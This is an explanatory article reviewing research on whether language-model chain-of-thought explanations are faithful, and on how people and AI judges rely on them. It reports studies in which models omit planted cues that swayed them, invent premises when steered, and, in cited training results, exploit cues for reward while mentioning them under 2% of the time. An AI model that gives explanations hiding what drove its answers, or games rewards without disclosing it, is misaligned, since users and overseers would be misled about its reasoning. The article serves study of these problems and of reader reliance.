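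Some of the silent cases may be coincidences. Answers followed the cue 43–58% of the time, and each scenario had one cue for each side, so a model that ignored the cues but always took a side would match about half of them. The researchers reduced this risk by keeping only cases where the model took no firm position without a cue.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling an explanation unfaithful because it omits the planted cue. Any explanation in words leaves out much of what happens inside a model, so one that omits the cue may be incomplete but accurate in what it includes. The planted-cue test classed at least 80% of the explanations from three small models as unfaithful, but many of these passed other tests. For example, replacing them with three dots changed the answer, so the model had been using them.

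They also found that explanations that never mention a cue can transmit part of its influence. If a professor's supposed opinion leads a model to generate arguments only for option B, and those arguments then lead it to answer B, the explanation isn't post hoc. But it omits why the model argued for only one side, which a reader would want to know.

Their other argument is weaker. When they sampled 16 explanations per question, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90% for one model, though it stayed below 50% for the other two. But a model that mentioned the cue in only one explanation in eight would reach

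$$1-\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{16}\approx0.88$$

Most users read only one explanation, which would omit the cue seven times out of eight. Extra samples hardly helped when the cue was hidden in the prompt's formatting.

Failing a planted-cue test is therefore clear evidence that the model's explanation omitted something, but passing reveals little about the rest of the explanation. Cues are also unusual influences. Young cites a study in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints in logic puzzles 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time, so even among hints, the admission rate for one kind doesn't hold for another.

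### Decoding the answer before the explanation begins

With access to a model's internal activity, researchers can look for the answer before the model has written anything. Cox and colleagues gave their models prompts that ended with "Let's think step by step:" and recorded the activity at the colon. This is a long list of numbers, or a vector. They averaged the vectors from questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

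$$\mathbf{w}=\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{yes}}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{no}}$$

The more closely the vector for a new question points in the direction of $\mathbf{w}$, the more strongly this *probe* predicts "yes". The researchers built it from 500 questions per task and tested it on 500 others. They scored it by *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" question gets a higher value than a randomly chosen "no" question, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

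| Task | AUC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 |
| Judging whether behaviour is acceptable | 0.993–0.998 |
| Judging whether a sports statement is plausible | 0.808–0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, where written reasoning generally helped most. For example, written reasoning raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B on this task from 65.4% to 89.6%. One would expect this pattern if the models worked out more of those answers while writing.

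To test whether the decoded leaning causes the answer or only predicts it, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of $\mathbf{w}$ to the model's activity while it wrote, a technique called *steering*. This flipped many answers, more than an equally strong push in a random direction did. The comparison matters because a strong enough push in any direction can reduce a model to guessing, which flips about half of its yes-or-no answers.

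When steering produced a wrong answer, the explanations often either invented premises or reached conclusions that didn't follow from their reasoning. For example, a model that had correctly judged it implausible for Lionel Messi to shoot a free throw wrote after steering that Messi is a basketball player, and judged the statement plausible. One model correctly worked out that a sports car was older than a jeep and a wagon, then accepted the statement that the sports car was the newest.

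In a random sample of 200 flipped answers, the AI judge put 47 under invented premises, 40 under conclusions that didn't follow, and 108 in a third category that had both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow. Incoherence became more common as the researchers pushed harder, so some of it probably came from damage to the model's general abilities. The invented premises are better evidence of rationalisation, because the model has to produce premises that fit the conclusion.

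The conclusions that didn't follow from the written reasoning are harder to interpret. An early decision could have determined the answer regardless of that reasoning. But the researchers kept steering while the model wrote the answer, so the steering may simply have made the word "yes" more likely. Stopping the steering just before the answer would separate these possibilities, which the researchers leave to future work.

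The method barely worked on the one reasoning model they tried, GPT-OSS 20B. Its answers were harder to decode on every task except anachronisms, and steering had almost no effect. Other reasoning models do show early decisions about whether to use a tool, which is easier to settle in advance than the result of a calculation. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could often decode, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would call a tool. Steering reversed 7–79% of these choices, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning often justified the reversal.

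A model can also settle on its answer partway through its explanation. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured the probability of each answer after every step of several models' reasoning. The models typically switched suddenly from changing guesses to a stable answer, often in a single step and well before the end. The steps up to that point help produce the answer, while the later ones, which left the probability unchanged, are post hoc.

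A probe may detect the word that the model is about to write instead of a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on puzzles with several candidate answers, reading the activity of Qwen3.5-4B just before it first named a wrong candidate. One probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time, while another identified the model's final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to chance. With a different model, task and type of probe, the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate, and the researchers can't say which of these changes was responsible. This problem affects probes used in the middle of the reasoning more than Cox and colleagues' probe, which reads the activity before any candidate has come up.

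A decodable answer also isn't necessarily the one the model would give if forced to answer immediately. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that the model's own favoured answer usually became correct and stayed correct only near the end of its reasoning. An answer decoded early is therefore much stronger evidence of a decision when forced answers and steering agree with it.

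### Models trained to reason post hoc

The difficulty with all these tests is that nobody knows for certain how an ordinary model reached its answer. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, tried to get around this by training models to have known faults. They chose three tasks, including counting business days between dates, on which another small model, Qwen3-4B, scored below 20% without written reasoning and above 90% with it.

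To create a post hoc reasoner, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on prompts that stated the correct answer and asked for plausible reasoning. They then compared the probability of the answer after the model's reasoning, $p_1$, with its probability when they told the model not to reason, $p_0$. Their *necessity* score is

$$\frac{\log p_1-\log p_0}{-(\log p_1+\log p_0)}$$

The score is near 1 if the answer becomes very unlikely without the reasoning, and 0 if the reasoning makes no difference. As training progressed, the post hoc reasoner's score fell further below its starting value, as it should.

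The correct answer remained in the post hoc model's prompt during the test, so almost any model could have given it without reasoning. The experiment shows that the score detects reasoning that is unnecessary because the prompt contains the answer, but not that it would detect a model that had settled on an answer by itself.

The formula can also mislead when the model is already confident. If the reasoning raises the probability of an answer from 0.1 to 0.9, the score is 0.91. If it raises it from 0.9 to 0.99, the score is still 0.83, although the model would have given that answer nine times out of ten without the reasoning. It makes sense to report both probabilities alongside the score.

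### Explaining an answer that the model has already seen

Developers often create after-the-fact explanations on purpose, because they have many questions with known answers but few with written solutions. *STaR* (2022) introduced a training method in which a model first tries to solve problems step by step. When it gets one wrong, it receives the correct answer and writes a rationale for that answer. The developers then train the model on the successful solutions and the rationales, and repeat the process.

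This improved performance on new problems, so text written to fit an answer can still teach a useful approach. But when a problem has only two possible answers, a model can often reach the right one through bad reasoning, so the method collects many poor rationales.

The underlying problem is that the model writes these explanations with the answer in view, from $p(R\mid Q,A)$, but will later have to reason without it, from $p(R\mid Q)$. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how much the visible answer guided each word. Using the entropy $H$ of the next token as the measure of uncertainty, they calculated

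$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[H(r_t\mid Q,r_1,\dots,r_{t-1})-H(r_t\mid Q,A,r_1,\dots,r_{t-1})\Big]$$

for an explanation of $T$ tokens $r_1,\dots,r_T$. The more certain the answer makes the model about what to write next, the higher the result.

To keep the answer from showing in the explanation, Peng and colleagues told the model to "Reason step by step, but do not reveal the answer until the end." The score for word overlap between the explanation and the answer fell slightly, from 41.9 to 40.2, but the score for the answer's influence on each word of the explanation rose from 47.5 to 52.5. With a more forceful version of the instruction, the influence score was 52.7. The researchers rescaled both scores against reference texts.

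They compare this to people who are told not to think of a white bear and then can't stop thinking of one. A model that has to avoid revealing an answer may have to keep track of it at every step. This is plausible, but the measurements show only that the influence is stronger, not why.

It worked better to have the model first write a skeleton of the reasoning and then fill it in. The skeleton listed steps such as "plan" or "infer", with short descriptions that contained no results. The answer's influence on each word fell to 33.3. Training other models on these explanations also gave better results than training them on explanations written under instructions to hide the answer.

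Even so, training on explanations of known answers lowered accuracy outside the subjects it covered. Qwen3-8B scored 70.0% on the 2025 AIME before this training, 33.3% after training on ordinary explanations, and 44.2% after training with the best version of the skeleton method. The training questions included little competition mathematics, which probably explains part of the drop.

This is another reason to leave candidate answers out of the first call of a two-step prompt. Asking the model not to reveal the answer mostly makes the answer's influence harder to see.

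### Training for more faithful reasoning

Rewarding correct answers doesn't reliably make explanations faithful. Young reports that in Anthropic's 2025 study, this training improved faithfulness modestly, but the gains soon levelled off. When training increased the models' use of cues to earn rewards, they mentioned using the cues less than 2% of the time.

Rewarding models for mentioning cues would raise their scores on planted-cue tests, but Zaman and Srivastava warn that it could teach them to mention cues instead of reporting what influenced them. A better target may be simulatability, which is how well someone who has read the explanation can predict the model's answers to related questions. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) takes this approach. An explanation that leaves out the real cause should lead to wrong predictions when the question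 changes, even if nobody planted a cue to test for that cause.

### Problems that the model can't solve directly

The evidence of post hoc reasoning comes disproportionately from easy questions. But on the tasks that Liu and colleagues chose, Qwen3-4B was wrong more than 80% of the time without written reasoning and right more than 90% of the time with it. The model must therefore have reached most of those correct answers while writing. The content of the text is the most likely cause, unless filler of the same length works equally well.

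DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on the graduate-level science questions fits this account. Boppana and colleagues also found that a model backtracked or announced a sudden realisation almost exclusively in responses where their probes detected large shifts in the answer it leaned towards. These passages generally seem to reflect real uncertainty about the question, even though they can look theatrical.

An early leaning doesn't make an explanation wrong either. A doctor may suspect measles on seeing a rash and then list the features of the rash that support the diagnosis. Those same features may well have caused the suspicion. Similarly, a model may lean towards "anachronism" because the passage puts an iPhone in the Second World War, and then give that as its reason. Cox and colleagues found some support for this, since the directions their probes identified seemed to represent general concepts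 such as "impossible" more than a particular answer.

Which questions are easy depends on the model. Lanham and colleagues found that larger, more capable models gave less faithful reasoning on most of their tasks. Boppana and colleagues found that, on the recall questions, larger models' answers were easier to decode at the start of the reasoning. Each new generation of models can answer more questions directly, and Claude Opus 4.5 can do so even for some competition mathematics problems. An explanation that helped one model reach its answer may therefore be post hoc in its successor, so researchers have to repeat the tests on new models.

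## Deciding how far a reader can rely on the explanation

A reader who has only a question, an answer and an explanation can't run the tests for post hoc explanations. Readers usually want to know whether the answer is right or how the model will answer the next question, and an explanation can help with one but not the other.

### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Simulatability is how well readers can predict a model's answers to other questions after reading its explanation of one answer. In an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" If it does, the reader's prediction was right, even though penguins can't fly. If it answers "no", the explanation misled the reader about the model.

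Readers can often predict a model's answers without any explanation, for example by assuming that the model is usually right. The useful measure is therefore the gain. If $Q$ is the original question, $A$ the model's answer, $R$ the explanation, $a'$ the model's answer to the changed question and $\hat a$ the reader's prediction, then

$$\text{gain}=P(\hat a=a'\mid Q,A,R)-P(\hat a=a'\mid Q,A)$$

If readers predict 70 of 100 answers correctly without explanations and 82 with them, the gain is 12 points.

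Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured this gain with 32 students and two small classifiers. One classified film reviews as positive or not, and the other predicted from census data whether people earned over $50,000. The students studied examples of a classifier's decisions, predicted its decisions on new cases, studied the same examples again with explanations, and predicted again. The researchers balanced the cases by whether the classifier was right, so guessing the true answer didn't help.

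LIME, one of the five kinds of explanation, lists the words or features that counted most towards a decision and gives each a weight. It raised students' prediction accuracy by 11.3 points on the income data but by only 1.0 on the reviews. Another kind, which compares a case with a typical example, raised accuracy by 9.5 points when students predicted decisions on altered cases. The 11.3-point and 9.5-point gains were the only significant ones in 20 overlapping comparisons, where chance alone would produce about one. Some of the gain could also come from practice, because students always made predictions without explanations first and with them second.

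Chen and colleagues applied the idea to written explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long superseded. For each explanation, language models wrote changed versions of the original question. People then judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each new question, and the researchers counted how often the model that had written the explanation gave that answer. On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, it did so about 80% of the time.

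That is better than a coin toss, but it isn't a gain, because nobody made predictions without the explanations. The models answered 75.9% of the original questions correctly, so a reader who knew the facts and assumed the model did too might have predicted almost as well. (This is only a rough comparison, since the changed questions were different ones.)

Putting the explanation before or after the answer made little difference. On the yes-or-no questions, readers predicted correctly 77.3% of the time when GPT-3.5 explained first and 76.8% when it explained afterwards. For GPT-4, the figures were 81.1% and 83.9%. On a second task, choosing the better of two replies, GPT-4 made the predictions in place of human readers, and explaining first was ahead by 1.1 points for GPT-3.5 and 1.5 for GPT-4. Models sometimes arrive at an answer before they write the explanation, so whether the explanation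 comes first is a poor guide to how much it reveals.

How convincing an explanation sounds is also a poor guide to how far a reader can rely on it. People's plausibility ratings correlated at only 0.01 with how well the explanations predicted the model's answers. Noisy ratings can't account for this, because agreement between raters was much higher, at 0.39. Hase and Bansal also found that students' ratings didn't predict which explanations helped them.

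### Whether readers accept more wrong answers

Most people read an explanation to decide whether to accept the answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictional assistant. The researchers prepared the assistant's replies, half of which were wrong, and varied whether the replies included an explanation and links to sources.

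In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose problems that their participants mostly couldn't solve. The participants were high-school graduates, who judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to questions from a competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. Again, half the answers were wrong. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw different supporting text.

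| Experiment | What readers saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| | Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| | Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| | Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | +6.2 |
| | Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | +16.0 |
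| | The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | +21.0 |
| | Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | +15.0 |
| | Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | +20.8 |

The last column shows how well readers told right answers from wrong ones. It starts below zero for Kim and colleagues because they deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made their readers accept more right answers and more wrong ones, and the researchers report no significant difference between the two increases. Sources were the only addition that led readers to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of the drop in wrong answers accepted.

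The data from Palod and colleagues do not fully support their abstract, which describes reasoning traces and post hoc explanations as "persuasive but not informative" and says that they raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points but did not change acceptance of wrong ones. Readers who saw it were right 60.4% of the time overall, the same as readers who saw arguments for and against, the format that the paper recommends. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, by 3.8 points. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so differences of 7 points or less could easily be chance, including the apparent advantage of arguments for and against.

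The helpfulness ratings are more troubling. In 83.0% of cases, readers said that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the model's actual reasoning. Yet a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote those arguments after DeepSeek-R1 had answered.

Other experiments also suggest that explanations make people agree with an AI more often, whether it is right or wrong. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 people use GPT-4o's predictions to judge whether students had passed a course or whether people earned above a threshold. Explanations made participants follow both right and wrong predictions more often and didn't significantly change their accuracy, however persuasive the wording was. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised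 *appropriate reliance*, which means following good advice and overriding bad advice, by 2.1 and 3.8 points, but they raised agreement with right and wrong advice by similar amounts. When an AI is usually right, people can improve on this measure just by agreeing with it more.

Readers can also miss mistakes in the explanation itself. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) showed people explanations of moral judgements, some with errors inserted. People tended to trust the model more when they agreed with its verdict (a correlation of 0.82) and less when they noticed an error (−0.45). Because trust was more closely tied to agreement, the paper infers that people mainly judged the verdict rather than the reasoning. That is plausible, but the correlations can't rule out that convincing reasoning persuaded people to accept the verdict and also raised their trust.

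### Highlighted Chain of Thought

Making an explanation easier to check can also make people check it less. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) introduced *Highlighted Chain of Thought*, in which a model repeats the question with tags around the key facts, then marks where its solution uses each fact. The reader sees each fact in the same colour in the question and the answer. In the jacket problem, "25%" might be yellow in the question and in the step that uses it.

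To test the highlights, the researchers gave 63 students solutions to arithmetic and reading questions. Half of the solutions were wrong. Some students saw the highlights and others saw the same solutions without them. Everyone had at most two minutes to decide whether an answer was correct.

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 62.4 seconds | 47.3 seconds |
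| Right answers judged correctly | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 72.2% | 54.8% |

With the highlights, readers took about a quarter less time but accepted 45% of the wrong answers instead of 28%. The evidence that highlights made readers less accurate at judging wrong answers is also stronger than the evidence that they made readers more accurate at judging right ones. If the spreads printed with these averages are standard deviations across readers, and the two groups were about equal in size, the fall in accuracy on wrong answers is about 2.6 standard errors, while the rise on right answers is only 0.9.

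Whether highlights improve readers' overall accuracy depends on how often the model is right. If that share is $p$, the two versions break even when

$$5.7\,p=17.4\,(1-p)$$

which gives $p\approx0.75$. With a model that is right 90% of the time, highlights would raise readers' accuracy from about 78% to 81.5%, and the paper likewise estimates an overall benefit on realistic data. But out of 1,000 such answers, 100 would be wrong, and readers would accept about 45 of those instead of 28.

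### Useful evidence or persuasive text

Some researchers argue that explanations are useful evidence because a reader can examine them. A reader can test the claim that "the two changes cancel out", whereas an answer of 80 euros doesn't show how it was reached. Critics reply that language models write fluent support for any answer, including wrong ones, and that readers take fluency as a sign of quality. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, readers rated explanations of right and wrong answers almost identically, at 5.52 and 5.51 out of 7.

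The best data for the first view come from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). On questions from the American law-school admission test, people who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5%, and people who also saw its explanation scored 72.5%. The AI was right on 60% of the questions. People who saw explanations followed its right answers more often, and when it was wrong they found the correct answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people who saw only its answer. Each group had only 20 people, but the difference in accuracy is large enough to be convincing.

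The same researchers found no such benefit on visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when people saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same, at 48.8%, when they saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation.

One likely reason for the contrast is that some explanations are easier to check than others. A law-school question contains the whole argument, so a reader can compare each sentence of the explanation with it. A description of a visual rule is harder to check against the panels. Sun found something similar in fact-checking, where explanations did not increase over-reliance compared with no explanation, and participants often used the evidence to identify persuasive but misleading explanations.

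Highlighted Chain of Thought shows that being able to check a solution isn't enough. Its questions also contained the information readers needed, but the colours may have made it seem that someone had already compared the solution with the question. The colours show only that a solution mentions a fact, which it may still use incorrectly.

The layout of an explanation also affects whether people find errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's solutions in six formats, some with an inserted error. Readers found the faulty step 95.5% of the time in a plain chain of thought, but only 57.1% when the model first wrote a plan and then carried it out. The plan was nonetheless the most popular format. It also seemed to produce more false alarms on correct solutions (19.2% compared with 7.7%), but each reader judged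 each format only once, so the difference is probably between about five false alarms and two.

Structure can help if it lets the reader work through the solution. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people found the exact faulty step 85.2% of the time with an interactive graph and 66.1% with an ordinary chain of thought. People reading plain text scored much lower here than in the experiment by Lim and colleagues, which suggests that the errors were harder to spot. The percentages are therefore comparable only within each experiment.

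Explanations can also sway models that grade other models' answers. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models an image, a question and a proposed answer. On average, the models rejected 42.4% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation, but only 29.7% when they saw a short justification. They also rejected fewer right answers, so their overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points and did not reflect most of the change. Generic text with no specific support for the answer did not have this effect. Two of the newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw a justification.

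Explanations can contain real evidence about an answer, but readers don't reliably separate that evidence from the persuasive effect of the writing.

### Working rules

A reader can test an explanation by using it to predict the model's answer to a changed question. If, in the explanation, the jacket's price rises by a quarter of the sale price, the reader can change the rise to 50% and ask again in a new conversation. The explanation implies an answer of 60 + 30 = 90 euros. An answer of 100 would suggest that the model calculated the percentage from the original price. Several changed questions are better than one, especially for yes-or-no answers, where a prediction has a one in two chance of being right by luck. Without such a test, a reader can infer only that the model produced this explanation with this answer.

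**Readers can reject an answer whose explanation contradicts itself, but a consistent explanation doesn't show that the answer is right.** In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, one wrong reply put more than two-thirds of South America's people in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Readers accepted 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83.3% of those whose explanations didn't. A model that makes an early mistake often builds a coherent argument on it, so many wrong answers will come with no contradiction to find.

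A reader can check arithmetic and logic from the reply itself, but needs an outside source to check a population figure or a legal rule. Links to sources help only if people open them, and 189 of the 308 participants never did. When the assistant was wrong, participants who opened a source got 37.0% of questions right, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. The links may not explain all of this difference, because more careful readers may also be more likely to open them.

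**A clear explanation doesn't show how the model reached its answer.** Readers found another model's after-the-fact argument more enlightening than the real reasoning. Claims about what caused an answer need to be checked with the tests for post hoc and unfaithful explanations.

**The same caution applies to hints.** These experiments used full explanations, so their figures don't directly apply to hints. A one-sentence hint gives a reader less to check, and a model can follow a correct hint with a wrong calculation. A reader can reasonably use the hint to help solve the problem independently, but it isn't evidence that the model's answer is right.

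Plain steps in order are worth requesting when someone has to find errors. Arguments against the answer are also worth requesting because they take little extra effort, although the evidence that they help is still weak.

**Leave the explanation out when accepting a wrong answer would cost too much.** Suppose that an explanation raises acceptance of right answers by $a$ points and of wrong ones by $b$ points, and that accepting a wrong answer is $r$ times as costly as rejecting a right one. With a model that is right a share $p$ of the time, showing the explanation is worthwhile only if

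$$p\,a>r\,(1-p)\,b$$

For a model that is right 90% of the time, the figures for highlights give a limit of $r\approx3$. The ordinary explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment ($a=11.0$, $b=4.6$) give a limit of about 21. These limits are rough and ignore any time saved, but they show why highlights might suit a homework checker but not a system that checks drug doses.

Readers in both experiments in the first table accepted more than half of the wrong answers even without an explanation. For high-stakes decisions, it is safer for readers to commit to their own answer before seeing the model's, and to be given sources instead of an argument. A model grading the answer should normally not see the explanation, unless it has to grade the explanation too. Telling the grader to be cautious or to solve the problem first gave only limited and inconsistent protection in tests by Cai and colleagues.
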